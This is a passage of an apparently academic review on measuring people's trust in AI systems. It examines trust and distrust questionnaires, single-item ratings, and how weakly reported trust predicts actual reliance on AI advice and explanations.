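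Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2025), in *To Trust or Distrust AI*, tested this on 1,485 US residents. Each participant watched two videos, one of a self-driving car and one of a chatbot. The AI worked well in one video and failed in the other. In the failures, the car seemed not to slow down for a pedestrian, or the chatbot gave wrong answers to simple questions, such as saying that 50 is bigger than 5000. Participants completed the 12 items after each video, which produced 2,970 questionnaires. The researchers then used three common measures of fit to compare a one-factor model with a model that had separate factors for trust and distrust.

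| Measure of fit | Desired value | One factor | Two factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMSEA | below .06 | .157 | .103 |
| SRMR | .08 or less | .085 | .051 |
| CFI | .95 or more | .887 | .952 |

SRMR is the easiest of these to interpret because it is roughly the typical gap between predicted and observed correlations. The loadings show that the unfavourable statements have more in common with one another than a single trust factor can explain. The single-factor model predicts a correlation of only .49 between being "suspicious" of the AI and being "wary" of it, whereas the two-factor model predicts .67. The two-factor model fits better but still not well, since its RMSEA is far from the desired value. The item "I am familiar with the AI" has a loading of only .49 and seems to measure something other than trust.

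Trust and distrust correlated at −.70, weaker than the −.95 that Jian and colleagues had reported. Much of this correlation came from the difference between the videos, because a failing AI lowered trust and raised distrust in nearly everyone. The published means and standard deviations imply that the correlation averaged about −.46 among people who watched the same video. That figure is more relevant to a study in which all participants use the same AI, where trust scores would account for about a fifth of the variation in distrust scores.

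The item "I can trust the AI" loaded .95 on the trust factor, so a single item like it represents the other favourable statements well. But it may miss distrust. Suppose two participants both rate their trust at 2. One is new to the AI and has no reason yet to trust or distrust it, while the other has caught it making mistakes and now checks everything. They will probably treat its next piece of advice differently. A high rating can also hide distrust. Scharowski and colleagues give the example of someone who rightly trusts a chatbot to write poems but also rightly distrusts it as a source of scientific literature.

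A good explanation of a bad answer should make people more suspicious. If trust and distrust are separate, a single trust item could miss part of that effect.

### An attitude or an effect of wording

The distrust factor may come from the wording of the items, since all five distrust items are unfavourable and all seven trust items are favourable. People who read quickly, or who tend to rate any statement highly, will answer the two groups inconsistently, and factor analysis will then find two factors even if there is only one attitude. Scharowski and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and note that similar artefacts have appeared in questionnaires about usability and website design.

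They argue that trust and distrust are two attitudes, partly on the basis of how participants felt during the videos. Positive feelings correlated at .41 with trust and −.17 with distrust, while negative feelings correlated at −.32 with trust and .46 with distrust. The two correlations in each pair differ in size, but they should be equal if distrust were trust reversed.

But this pattern would also appear if trust and distrust were exact opposites and people had a habit of giving high marks. Suppose trust and distrust correlate with positive feelings at .29 and −.29, and the habit adds .12 to both correlations. The results are .41 and −.17, as observed. For negative feelings, adding .07 to correlations of −.39 and .39 gives −.32 and .46. If the habit accounted for about a tenth of the variation in each score, it and random error together would also turn a perfect correlation of −1 between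 trust and distrust into −.70.

The other argument comes from a theoretical tradition that Scharowski and colleagues trace to the sociologist Niklas Luhmann. In this tradition, trust is calm and lets people take risks, while distrust is more emotional and leads them to protect themselves. Two earlier studies of the questionnaire, one on automation and one on an AI that valued property, had also found two factors. The theory is a good reason to measure both attitudes, but neither it nor the earlier studies, which used the same items, can show that these five items measure distrust rather than the effects of their wording. A better test would be to rewrite some of the items, for example by replacing "deceptive" with "honest". The new item should stay with the distrust items, with its sign reversed, if content matters, but move to the trust items if wording does.

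McGrath and colleagues, whose item correlations appear in the previous section, studied the same questionnaire. They too found two factors and could not rule out that these were an artefact. In their exploratory analysis, "I am wary of the system" loaded on both factors, at .40 and .48. They consider a single score acceptable because the 12 items are so consistent, whereas Scharowski and colleagues strongly advise against one. Separate scores seem safer, since a researcher can combine them later. Whether a single item omits anything important depends on whether the two factors are real or an artefact.

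### Predicting what people say they would do

McGrath and colleagues also tested whether the questionnaire responds to differences between systems and predicts use. In two studies with 270 participants each, people read a short description of an AI. In one, a virtual assistant had previously helped "you" choose a phone plan. Some participants read that the plan it listed first had worked well, and others read that the plan had poor reception and too little data. Average trust differed between the good and bad versions by 1.5 to 2.5 standard deviations, depending on the system. If ratings follow a bell curve, a difference of 2 standard deviations means that about 98% of those who read the bad version would report less trust than the average reader of the good one.

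The researchers then chose three items for a short form, covering confidence in the AI assistant, its reliability and whether the participant can trust it. In two further studies, with 182 and 180 participants, about half answered the short form and half the full questionnaire. The short form was slightly more sensitive, with differences of 2.1 and 1.9 standard deviations, compared with 1.6 and 1.8 for the full version. This is plausible, since the full version includes weaker items such as the one about familiarity. No one answered both forms, so these studies do not show how closely a person's two scores would agree.

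The short form's three items are about competence or general trust, not honesty. McGrath and colleagues point out that the form still detected differences in integrity. But in the low-integrity description, the assistant listed sponsored plans first without saying so, and "you" ended up with a plan that cost more than necessary. Participants may have reacted to the bad result as much as to the dishonesty.

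The studies tested convergent and discriminant validity by asking participants, before they read the descriptions, how readily they trust machines and how readily they trust people. Readiness to trust machines correlated with trust in the described system at .13 to .37 in the first two studies, and more strongly among people who had read that the system performed well. Readiness to trust people was mostly unrelated to trust in the system, so the questionnaire measures more than how trusting someone is.

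To test predictive validity, the researchers had participants rate their agreement, on a seven-point scale, with three statements about their intentions, such as "I would follow the system's recommendation". They first predicted these intentions from age, education, gender, the two kinds of readiness to trust, and the version of the description, then added the 12-item trust score as a predictor.

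| System | What the descriptions varied | Variance explained without trust | With trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-driving car | performance | 35% | 77% |
| Virtual assistant | performance | 42% | 73% |
| Medical diagnosis app | performance | 64% | 88% |
| Self-driving car | integrity | 32% | 70% |
| Virtual assistant | integrity | 54% | 74% |
| Airline booking app | integrity | 49% | 80% |

Models that explain 70% or more of the variance are rare in psychology, but trust accounted for only part of this figure. It added 20 to 42 percentage points, and much of the rest came from which version of the description participants read. Participants read a few sentences about a past success or failure instead of using an AI, so they all had the same salient fact in mind and little else to go on. Someone who uses a real system sees a mixed record, has her own view of each case and may be in a hurry.

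Participants also only had to say whether they intended to follow a recommendation, which had no consequences for them. McGrath and colleagues note that people do not always act as they intend, and recommend repeating the tests with actual behaviour.

Shared-method variance is also a problem, because the same people rated trust and intentions on seven-point scales within minutes of each other. Participants may have had a habit of giving high marks, and they may also have wanted their answers to be consistent. Someone who has just marked 6 for "I can trust the system" may feel she should also give a high mark for following its advice.

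The habit of giving high marks probably had little effect in these studies. If it had a large effect, people's ratings of how readily they trust others should have correlated with their scores on the short form, which has no unfavourable items to cancel out the habit, but the correlations were only −.02 and .14. This check cannot detect a wish to be consistent, or a general impression of the described system that affects every later answer.

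The two sets of questions may also be too similar. "I can trust the system" correlated with intentions (.81 to .92) almost as strongly as with the rest of the trust questionnaire (.84 to .91). An item that correlates about as strongly with another construct as with its own has poor discriminant validity. If trust and intention truly correlated at .60, shared method would have to account for at least three quarters of the variation in both ratings to produce an observed correlation of .90 by itself. More likely, people who read about an imaginary assistant see little difference between trusting it and being willing to follow it.

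The selection of items adds to this overlap. McGrath and colleagues chose items for the short form partly by how strongly each one correlated with intentions. They tested the final form on new participants, so its success is not specific to one sample. Models with the short form explained 85% and 88% of the variance in intentions. Its internal consistency was also very high, with a Cronbach's alpha of .97. Razin and Feigh (2023), in *Converging Measures and an Emergent Model*, treat values above .95, or even .90, as a sign of redundant items. The three items may therefore in effect be one question.

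### Single items beside longer scales

Some studies have directly compared single items with scales for AI, although they measured slightly different attitudes. Montag and Ali (2025), in *Can We Assess Attitudes Toward AI with Single Items?*, gave German-speaking samples of 151 and 386 people one item on positive attitudes to AI in general, one on negative attitudes, and two established questionnaires. The single items correlated moderately to strongly with the longer measures, and all the measures were related to trust in ChatGPT. In the smaller sample, a short scale for acceptance of AI predicted that trust best.

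In the larger sample, the positive item, rated on five points, correlated at .75 to .82 with positive scales of two and 12 items, which is good agreement for a single item. The negative item agreed less well with the negative scales, at .63 to .72, and was more strongly related to the positive item, at about −.75. The longer positive and negative scales were less strongly related to each other, at −.48 to −.62. Adding a single distrust item to a trust item may therefore not recover the distinction that Scharowski and colleagues found. People who see two such questions side by side may answer the second by reversing their answer to the first.

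Longer scales separate positive and negative attitudes more clearly. The *Artificial Intelligence Attitudes Inventory (AIAI)* treats them as distinct constructs rather than opposites. Its developers used answers from 604 US adults to reduce it from 96 items to two sets of eight. The objection about wording also applies here if the negative set consists of unfavourable statements.

Two studies from 2026 compare a single trust rating with longer scales by testing whether the same event changes both. Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows*, had 157 people plan a course schedule with a human advisor, in most cases with an AI assistant checking the advisor's work. Some advisors overlooked an invalid course, and either the advisor or the AI then corrected the mistake. Participants rated how trustworthy the advisor was from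 1 to 100. They also rated the advisor's expertise with seven items, integrity with five and benevolence with four.

The advisor's errors accounted for 12% of the variance in the single rating and 13% in the expertise scale, but only 6% in the integrity scale and 4% in the benevolence scale. The single rating was thus about as sensitive to the errors as the seven-item expertise scale. This similarity is partly due to the study's design, since overlooking a course is a failure of competence.

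In a second study, Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026) showed 166 people a video of a technician scanning a patient's leg for a blood clot. The technician worked without AI, called on an AI for checks, or had an AI monitoring the scan automatically. Again, the single trust rating changed along with the technician's perceived expertise, while the arrangements had no significant effect on perceived integrity or benevolence. If ratings of AI systems behave similarly, "I trust the AI" may mostly mean "I think the AI is good at this". But the single ratings in both studies were about a human expert, and finding that the rating and a scale respond to the same change is weaker evidence than a correlation between them.

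Scharowski and colleagues advise against single items, yet used one to check whether their videos differed in risk. On a slider from 0 to 100, the average rating was 24 for the AI that worked well and 67 for the one that failed. A single item can easily detect a difference that large, but it is harder to establish whether the item measures the intended attitude and only that attitude.

### Separating trust, confidence and helpfulness

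Some evidence suggests that participants can keep similar ratings separate when they are about different things. In Kim and colleagues' course-planning study, participants rated both the advisor and the AI assistant on the same three seven-point agreement items, such as "is trustworthy". The advisor's errors lowered ratings of the advisor but had no significant effect on ratings of the AI. If participants had recorded only one general impression, both sets of ratings should have fallen. The medical study produced the same pattern, although Kim and colleagues did not test whether the effects on the two sets of ratings differed significantly.

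What participants rate when they report trust, decision confidence and perceived helpfulness is harder to tell apart than an advisor and an AI assistant, who are visibly separate actors. This is because an AI's answer and its explanation usually appear together, and a participant who accepts the answer adopts it as her own decision.

The closest evidence on trust and confidence comes from older automation research that pairs an item on trust with one on self-confidence, meaning a person's confidence in doing the task alone. Razin and Feigh report that researchers have often validated and replicated this practice. Self-confidence can be high when trust is low, but decision confidence may rise with trust because the person's final answer may have come from the AI. Evidence that trust differs from self-confidence therefore doesn't show that it differs from decision confidence.

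A multitrait-multimethod test, which the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske introduced in 1959, would directly examine whether the ratings measure separate things. Researchers measure several attitudes, each by at least two methods that differ as much as possible. Behaviour is a poor second method for trust because people also rely on an AI for other reasons. But researchers could interview participants about the AI, their decisions and the explanations, and have a different person score each topic without seeing the ratings. The table gives invented correlations for such a study.

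| | Trust rating | Confidence rating | Helpfulness rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence rating | .30 | | |
| Helpfulness rating | .40 | .30 | |
| Trust in interview | .50 | .10 | .20 |
| Confidence in interview | .10 | .50 | .10 |
| Helpfulness in interview | .20 | .10 | .50 |

Each of the three correlations of .50 is between two measures of the same attitude. They show convergent validity, and they should be the highest in the table. They are higher than the correlations between different attitudes, both across methods and within the ratings, so the ratings also have discriminant validity.

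The table also shows shared-method variance. Trust and helpfulness correlate at .40 when both are ratings, but at only .20 when one is a rating and the other comes from an interview. If the two methods measure the attitudes equally well, the difference of .20 comes from the shared rating format and occasion. A researcher with only the ratings could not tell how much of the .40 reflected a relationship between the attitudes themselves.

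If the correlations of .50 were only .25, the trust rating would correlate more strongly with the helpfulness rating than with what the same person said about trust in an interview. That would suggest that the ratings mostly reflect a general impression or a habit of answering.

Saris and colleagues used this kind of design to estimate the quality of the survey questions discussed in the previous section. The validation studies by Scharowski, McGrath, Kim and their colleagues did not test the three ratings this way, because none measured decision confidence or the helpfulness of an explanation. The participants who watched videos or read descriptions had made no decision to be confident about. Scharowski and colleagues recommend that future tests of convergent and discriminant validity go beyond simple correlations.

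A less expensive design would keep the seven-point agreement items and add a differently worded question about each attitude on a later page, with a different response scale. This would miss habits that affect all of a person's answers, so it would underestimate the shared-method variance. It would still show whether "I trust the AI" agrees more closely with another question about trust than with "The explanation helped me decide". Researchers should calculate the correlations separately for each version of the AI or explanation. Otherwise, a version that participants like better in every respect will raise all three ratings and inflate the correlations between them.

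## Do people who report more trust rely more on the AI?

McGrath and colleagues found that trust ratings predict very well whether people say they would follow an AI's recommendation. The ratings are much worse at predicting whether people actually follow it. People who report more trust rely on the AI somewhat more on average, but the correlations are mostly between .1 and .4. This could mean that the ratings are poor measures of trust, or that trust is only one of several reasons for following advice.

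### Reviews of automation research

Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, reviewed studies of automation that measured both trust and dependence, their term for reliance, and found that the average correlation across people was quite low. Patton had covered the same ground in her 2023 dissertation, *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*. She found 14 relevant articles and tabulated 25 correlations between a trust rating and how often people used the automation or agreed with it. The correlations ranged from −.23 to .71. She gives the average as .15 in one place and .13 in another, and weighting her table by sample size gives .16. At .15, trust accounts for about 2% of the variance in reliance.

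The extreme values come from very small studies. The correlation of .71 is from an experiment with six people, so its 95% confidence interval runs from −.24 to .97. The seven correlations from samples of 100 or more range from −.06 to .44 and average .20. Patton accepted any trust questionnaire, given at any point in a study, so her average mixes single items with long scales and early ratings with late ones. She also notes that one article gave the value of a significant correlation but not of a non-significant one, which may distort the average slightly.

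Some of the averages hide a difference between two kinds of reliance. A person can rely on an alarm system by accepting its alarms or by accepting its all-clears. In the three comparisons that Patton took from Huegli and colleagues, trust correlated at .13 to .20 with accepting an all-clear, but at −.22 to −.03 with accepting an alarm. These correlations are small, but they would partly cancel out in a measure that combines both kinds of reliance.

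Trust and reliance are more clearly related when researchers change the automation. Patton and Wickens found that making it more reliable raised both, but trust ratings rose twice as fast as dependence. *Weather Forecasting Automation Error Type, Reliability, and Transparency Affect Use and Corresponding Attitudes* (Short, 2026) cites three studies for this result. One of them, by Davenport and Bustamante, also contributed correlations of −.06 and .17 to Patton's table. Trust can therefore rise with a system's quality even where people who trust it more rely on it little more than others do. In Short's own experiments, with 208 and 163 participants, raising the reliability of a snowfall forecast from 70% to 90% increased trust, dependence and accuracy.

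A designer who used trust ratings to predict how much more people would use an improved system would therefore tend to overestimate the increase. The factor of two is less certain than the direction, because rating points and shares of decisions have no common unit. Comparing them requires standardising both, which makes the effect on the noisier measure look smaller.

### A study with an AI adviser

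Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Trust is the Same*, looked at the same relationship with AI advice and explanations. Their 298 participants imagined working in a university's student support office. They saw the grades, family background and finances of 15 students, and judged whether each would graduate or drop out. A simulated AI predicted each outcome and was right in 11 of the 15 cases (73%). Participants received no feedback until the end.

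About half of the participants saw the prediction immediately (the one-step workflow). The others gave their own answer first, then saw the prediction and could change their answer (the two-step workflow). Within each workflow, about half also saw an explanation, which listed the three facts about the student that best fitted the prediction and highlighted them in colour. After the last case, everyone completed a shortened version of the Human-Computer Trust questionnaire, which has several five-point items.

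The average trust score was 3.22, slightly above the midpoint. Participants agreed with the AI in 73% of cases, and those in the two-step workflow switched to its answer in 35% of initial disagreements. Reported trust correlated at .25 with both the agreement rate (95% confidence interval .14 to .35) and the switch rate (.09 to .39). The two behavioural measures correlated at .70 with each other.

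The effect of explanations on trust depended on the workflow. The table gives the mean trust scores.

| | One step | Two steps |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 3.25 | 3.20 |
| Explanation | 3.09 | 3.34 |
| Difference | −0.16 | +0.14 |

Explanations were associated with higher trust among people who had already committed to an answer, and lower trust among people who had not. An experiment with only one of these workflows would have produced a misleading general claim about explanations and trust. But the evidence for this reversal is weaker than it looks. It was significant in Spillner and colleagues' model, which adjusted for knowledge of the subject and experience with AI. In the raw means, each difference is only about one and a half times its standard error, and the contrast between them is about twice its standard error.

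Participants' behaviour did not show this pattern. Explanations had no significant effect on agreement or overreliance in either workflow. The two-step workflow raised the odds of accepting wrong advice by a factor of about 1.6, although it had no overall effect on reported trust. An earlier study had found the opposite effect on overreliance, which fell when people were made to answer first. Spillner and colleagues suggest that participants who had already spent time on a case were more open to the AI's suggestion.

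### A higher correlation in fact-checking

In their fact-checking study, Warren and colleagues found a correlation of .425 between trust and how often participants chose to use the AI's prediction. The difference from .25 is unlikely to be due to chance alone (p is about .03 in a standard test for two independent correlations).

The trust scale is one likely reason. Participants rate their agreement with ten statements from 1 to 5, for a total between 10 and 50. Six statements are about the AI's competence, honesty and good intentions, and four are about relying on it, including "I would not hesitate to use the information the AI system supplied to me". Participants who had just spent half an hour deciding whether to use the AI's predictions could answer that last one by remembering what they had done.

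*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* labels this scale "subjective reliance". If the label is right, .425 is the correlation between what people say about relying on the AI and how often they rely on it, and we learn little from it about trust as a separate attitude. Even a direct self-report of reliance would then account for only 18% of the variance in the behaviour. Separate correlations for the six trust items and the four reliance items would show how much the overlap matters, but neither text gives them.

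Trust was also related to which sources participants said they used. After each decision, participants ticked the sources they had based it on. Those with higher trust scores ticked the AI's explanation more often (r = .26) and the evidence documents less often (r = −.29). One participant wrote, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed". However, 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim, so those with higher trust may well have read the evidence but given it less weight.

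Warren and colleagues also report correlations of −.35, −.17 and −.35 between trust and use of the AI's prediction within the three explanation groups. These cannot be right if the overall correlation is .425, because the groups barely differed in average trust or use. Their average is −.29, the same as the correlation between trust and use of the evidence, so they are probably mislabelled.

Consistent with the evidence result, *A Meta-Analytic Approach to Investigating the Relationship Between Human-Automation Trust and Attention Allocation* combined three experiments and found that people with more trust in automation looked at it less. The average correlation between trust and visual monitoring was −.31, and Patton suggests that monitoring may be the best behavioural measure of trust. However, that average comes from two studies with 35 and six people. In a third study, where 45 participants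 could click to reveal more information before accepting the automation's suggestion, those who trusted it more clicked more often (r = .35). People can check because they are suspicious or because they are interested in what the system offers, and a count of clicks does not distinguish the two.

### Handing over the decision unseen

People need little trust in an AI to agree with it when they can see its answer and the answer looks right. *The Dynamics of Trust in XAI* (Abbaspour Onari, Baer and colleagues, 2026) used a stricter test. Its 360 participants practised on five mushrooms, with the AI's estimate and a chart of the features behind it. For each of 20 more mushrooms, they then either decided themselves whether it was edible or poisonous, without seeing any prediction, or handed the decision to the AI. A correct decision earned 15 points, while a wrong one lost 10 points in one group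 and 25 in the other. Participants learned immediately whether each decision was correct.

Participants rated their trust before and after the 20 decisions with one item. Its five options ran from "I distrust the model" through "I feel ignorant about the model" to "I trust the model". By the end, most participants said they tended to trust the AI, but they had delegated only 35% of the decisions. This lowered their scores, because they were wrong in 45% of the cases they decided themselves, while the AI was wrong in about 20% of the cases they gave it. With the smaller penalty, deciding alone earned an average of 3.8 points per mushroom and delegating earned about 10. With the larger penalty, deciding alone lost 2.9 points and delegating earned about 7.

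Abbaspour Onari and colleagues conclude that perceived trust (the rating) and demonstrated trust (the share of decisions delegated) are fundamentally different. The gap between favourable ratings and low delegation is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because no particular rate of delegation corresponds to "I have a tendency to trust the model". Someone could honestly choose that option and intend to delegate only the hardest third of the cases.

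The article doesn't report a correlation between the ratings and delegation, which would be more informative. It does report a significant relationship between delegation and the final rating after adjusting for the experimental groups, and the test statistic implies a partial correlation of about .11. The rating taken before the 20 decisions would better test whether trust leads people to delegate.

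The last column of the table restates each correlation as the share of people in the more trusting half who are also in the half that relies more on the AI. This conversion assumes that trust and reliance both follow bell curves. If trust and reliance were unrelated, the share would be 50%.

| Study | Trust measure | Behaviour | Correlation | Also in the high-reliance half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
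| Patton's review | various questionnaires | use or agreement | .15 | 55% |
| Spillner and colleagues | several five-point items | agreement rate | .25 | 58% |
| Spillner and colleagues | several five-point items | switch rate | .25 | 58% |
| Warren and colleagues | ten five-point items | use of the AI's prediction | .425 | 64% |
| Abbaspour Onari and colleagues | one item with five options | delegation | about .11 | 54% |

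### How much random error can explain

Random measurement error accounts for part of the gap between reported trust and reliance. If the trust scale used by Spillner and colleagues has a reliability of .90 and the behavioural measure a reliability of .70, correcting the correlation of .25 for attenuation gives .25 ÷ √(.90 × .70), or about .31, which is still low.

But the assumed reliability of .70 is probably too high for a session of 15 cases. Participants who answered first disagreed with the AI about six times on average. If a person switches 35% of the time in the long run, their switch rate over six disagreements would vary by chance with a standard deviation of about 19 percentage points. The observed standard deviation across people was 26 points. Chance could therefore account for a little over half of the variance, which leaves a reliability of about .46. With that reliability,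 the estimated true correlation is .39.

The agreement rate may be even less reliable. Its standard deviation across people was 12.5 points, and chance alone could produce one of up to 11 points over 15 cases. This upper limit assumes that every case was equally likely to produce agreement. Some cases were surely easier than others, so chance contributed less than that, but it is hard to say how much less. The true correlation between trust and agreement could well be higher than .31.

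Random error still cannot explain the whole gap. If trust and reliance were the same thing, their true correlation would be 1, and only random error would lower the observed correlation. The expected correlation with the switch rate would then be √(.90 × .46) = .64, far above the confidence interval's upper limit of .39. For the agreement rate, even the lowest reliability the calculation allows, about .16, gives an expected correlation of .38, slightly above the upper limit of .35.

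### When first answers happen to match

The agreement rate also depends on how often people's first answers match the AI's. If they keep an answer that the AI confirms, then

agreement rate = match rate + (1 − match rate) × switch rate

where the match rate is the share of first answers that equal the AI's. The average agreement and switch rates in Spillner and colleagues' study imply a match rate of about 59%. This is close to the 58% that we would expect if participants, who were right in 67% of their first answers, and the AI, which was right in 73%, made their mistakes independently.

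Three people who are equally willing to change their minds can have very different agreement rates.

| Match rate | Switch rate | Agreement rate |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 35% | 61% |
| 60% | 35% | 74% |
| 80% | 35% | 87% |

The third person looks much more reliant than the first, but only because she thinks more like the AI. If all three report the same trust, these differences weaken the correlation between trust and agreement. They can also inflate it. Spillner and colleagues point out that some people may report high trust because the AI's predictions usually fit their own intuition. Trust and agreement would then rise together, even if neither made anyone more willing to accept advice.

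However, matching answers are not the main reason for the low correlation, because the switch rate excludes them and still correlates with trust at only .25. The relationship was even weaker in the mushroom study, where participants could not match the AI's answer because they did not see it before deciding.

The fact-checking study has a similar problem, although it has no first answers to count. If a participant concludes from the evidence that a claim is false and sees that the AI agrees, she will probably choose to use its prediction. Her choice is then recorded as reliance on the AI, even though she relied on the evidence.

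### Other reasons to rely on an AI

Patton tested Lee and Moray's idea that reliance depends on trust relative to self-confidence, with tasks in which people could choose whether to use automation. In a simulated warehouse, people used the automation more when their trust was high and their self-confidence was low. She found the same relationship in a second experiment, in which participants had to detect hostile ships.

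Self-confidence can considerably weaken the correlation between trust and reliance. Suppose reliance depends only on trust minus self-confidence, and both vary equally across people. If trust and self-confidence are unrelated, trust correlates with reliance at .71. If they correlate at .50, because some people are confident about everything, that correlation falls to .50. The reliabilities of .90 and .70 assumed above would reduce it further, to an observed .40, even though trust affects every decision as much as self-confidence does.

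This may explain why, in Spillner and colleagues' study, participants who said they knew the subject well did not rely on the AI more, even though they reported more trust in it. Spillner and colleagues suggest that these participants trusted the AI because its predictions confirmed their own reasoning. If their knowledge also made them more confident in their own answers, that confidence could have offset the effect of trust on reliance. The study did not measure self-confidence, so this is a guess.

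The effect of risk is harder to assess. The size of the penalty had no significant effect on delegation in the mushroom study. This may be because a wrong answer carried the same penalty whether the participant or the AI gave it, so delegating was the better choice for anyone less accurate than the AI, at either penalty size. Risk would probably matter more if people were blamed more, or less, for an AI's mistakes than for their own.

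Workload can also weaken the link between trust and reliance, because a busy person may depend on automation that she doesn't trust. Short cites a 2025 study by Ku and colleagues in which trust predicted dependence better when workload was low. Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025) studied this problem in aviation in *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*. Patton's review of experiments that varied workload was inconclusive. In one experiment, people looked at the automated task less as their workload rose, even though their trust in the automation fell, perhaps because they were too busy to check it.

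Patton's experiments suggest that perceived effort matters more than the difficulty the researcher intended. In the warehouse task, which had two levels of difficulty, the level affected neither how much people used the automation nor their self-confidence. In the ship task, which had four levels, use differed only between the easiest and the hardest. In a third experiment, people's perceived workload influenced use.

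### Between people and within a person

All the correlations in the table compare different people, so they show whether someone with a high trust score relies on the AI more than someone with a low score, but not whether the same person relies on it more when her own trust rises. The two relationships can have opposite signs. In this invented example, three people use an AI in two sessions and rate their trust from 1 to 7 each time.

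| | Session 1: trust | Session 1: switch rate | Session 2: trust | Session 2: switch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person A | 5 | 20% | 6 | 30% |
| Person B | 4 | 40% | 5 | 50% |
| Person C | 3 | 60% | 4 | 70% |

Between the sessions, each person's trust rises by one point and their switch rate rises by ten percentage points. Yet within either session, the correlation between trust and switch rate across the three people is −1, so a researcher who saw only one session would conclude that trust makes people rely less. Person A may be an expert who thinks highly of the AI but seldom needs it, while person C may be a beginner who doubts the AI but doubts herself more.

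Everyone in Spillner and colleagues' study saw the same AI give the same 15 answers, so differences in trust had to come mostly from the participants, including their general readiness to trust and their habits in answering rating items.

The results on reliability are consistent with this, since changing the system moved trust and reliance in the same direction even though their correlation across people was low. They don't prove it, because some of these comparisons may involve different people using different systems. Patton's third experiment comes closer to proof, because it found that automation use was related to changes in the gap between trust and self-confidence.

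A single trust rating at the end of a session cannot explain why a person follows one piece of advice and rejects the next. Participants in the fact-checking study used the AI's prediction 73% of the time when it was right and 36% of the time when it was wrong. They also used it more when the AI was more certain. Most of them evidently judged each case on its merits, and a general attitude can only raise or lower the average of those judgements. Researchers would have to measure trust and reliance in several blocks of decisions to test whether a person's average trust and their deviations from that average each predict reliance.

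### Invalid ratings or two different things

Spillner and colleagues note that researchers often expect two measures of the same construct to correlate above .70, or at least above .50. They conclude from their correlation of .25 that reported trust and reliance are distinct constructs. The low correlation alone does not establish this, because a rating that measured nothing would also correlate weakly with behaviour.

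Trust ratings are still informative, because they respond to the quality of the system more strongly than behaviour does and correlated with reliance at .25 among 298 people. Trust ratings and reliance also seem to have partly different causes. Answering first made Spillner and colleagues' participants more likely to accept wrong advice without changing their average trust, while participants who rated their knowledge of the subject higher reported more trust but did not rely more on the AI. The result for knowledge is the weaker of the two, since a habit of agreeing with statements would raise both the knowledge and the trust ratings.

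The most plausible reading is therefore that reported trust and reliance are both real but distinct, and modestly related. A trust rating can be a reasonable measure of an attitude and still be a poor substitute for measuring what people do. Failing to predict reliance does not make the rating invalid, just as the switch rate is not invalid for failing to show what people think of the AI.

This conclusion is better supported for multi-item scales than for single items. The only study here that clearly used a single trust item found the weakest relationship, but that may be because it measured delegation instead of agreement. A study could measure how much of the relationship is missed with a single item by giving the same people one item and a full scale, then comparing both sets of ratings with the same decisions.

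## Experiments that vary the explanation: ratings against accuracy

A designer choosing between two explanations wants to know whether the one people rate higher also leads to better decisions. Experiments that vary the explanation come closer to answering this than the correlations in the previous section, which compare people who differ in trust rather than explanations that differ in quality. In most of these experiments, the higher-rated explanation did not make people more accurate overall, and in one it made them worse at catching the AI's mistakes.

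### Ingredient lists and example plates

*Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) reports an early experiment in which crowdworkers saw pictures of 24 plates of food. Participants decided whether fat made up at least a certain percentage of each plate's nutrients. A simulated AI recommended an answer for each plate and was right on 18 of the 24.

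The AI gave one of two kinds of explanation, which Buçinca and colleagues call deductive and inductive. Deductive explanations listed the main ingredients the AI had recognised, so that participants could apply general rules about which foods are fatty. Inductive explanations showed four plates that the AI had identified as similar. In one case the AI mistook churros with chocolate for sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce, and anyone who compared the example plates with the original could see the mistake.

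The 65 participants in the main group saw ingredient lists for half the plates and examples for the other half, in random order. Another 19 people saw recommendations without explanations, and 18 worked without an AI. Each rating was a single five-point agreement item. After every four plates, participants rated "I trust this AI to assess the fat content of food", and after each block of 12 they rated "This AI helped me assess the percent fat content". Neither item mentions the explanation.

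| | Ingredient list | Example plates | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust (1–5) | 3.68 | 3.44 | .01 |
| Helpfulness (1–5) | 3.92 | 3.65 | .06 |
| Accuracy when the AI was right | 81% | 78% | not significant |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong | 48% | 63% | .01 |

When asked to choose, 65% of participants said they had more trust in the AI that showed ingredient lists, and 68% found it more helpful. But these lists made people more likely to accept a wrong recommendation.

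The ratings and accuracy conflicted only on plates where the AI was wrong. Each block had just three of these, so the gap of 15 percentage points amounts to less than half a plate per person. Over all the plates, accuracy was about 73% with the lists and 74% with the examples, which is not a significant difference. If participants behaved the same way with a more accurate AI, the lists' small advantage on correct advice would outweigh their disadvantage on wrong advice once the AI was right more than 83% of the time. Buçinca and colleagues compared only averages, so we do not know whether the participants who trusted the lists more also missed more errors.

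### Any explanation against none

In the same experiment, participants who saw either kind of explanation gave higher ratings and made better decisions than those who saw only recommendations, so ratings and accuracy agreed in this comparison.

| | Explanation | No explanation | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust (1–5) | 3.56 | 3.17 | .0008 |
| Helpfulness (1–5) | 3.78 | 3.26 | .03 |
| Accuracy | 74% | 68% | .02 |

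These p-values make the evidence look stronger than it is. The comparison involves 84 people, only 19 of whom saw no explanation. An analysis that treated each person as one observation would have 82 degrees of freedom (the number of independent observations minus the number of group means). For accuracy, Buçinca and colleagues report 2,014, which is 84 people times 24 answers, minus two. The analysis therefore seems to treat every answer as if it came from a different person.

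This matters because answers from one person resemble each other. Someone who knows a lot about nutrition will be right more often on every plate. If two answers from the same person correlated at only about .02, the difference in accuracy would probably no longer be significant. The trust result, with 483 degrees of freedom, would lose significance if a person's repeated trust ratings correlated at about .40 or more, which is likely when the same question is asked within minutes. The helpfulness result should remain significant after the correction, because people without explanations seem to have given only one such rating each, judging by its 147 degrees of freedom.

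The ratings of the two kinds of explanation do not have this problem. Buçinca and colleagues tested them with 64 degrees of freedom, one fewer than the number of participants. They also repeated both online experiments with an almost identical set-up and got the same main results. The repetition makes the conflict between trust and error detection more credible, but it adds less support to the comparison with no explanation if they analysed it in the same way as the original experiments.

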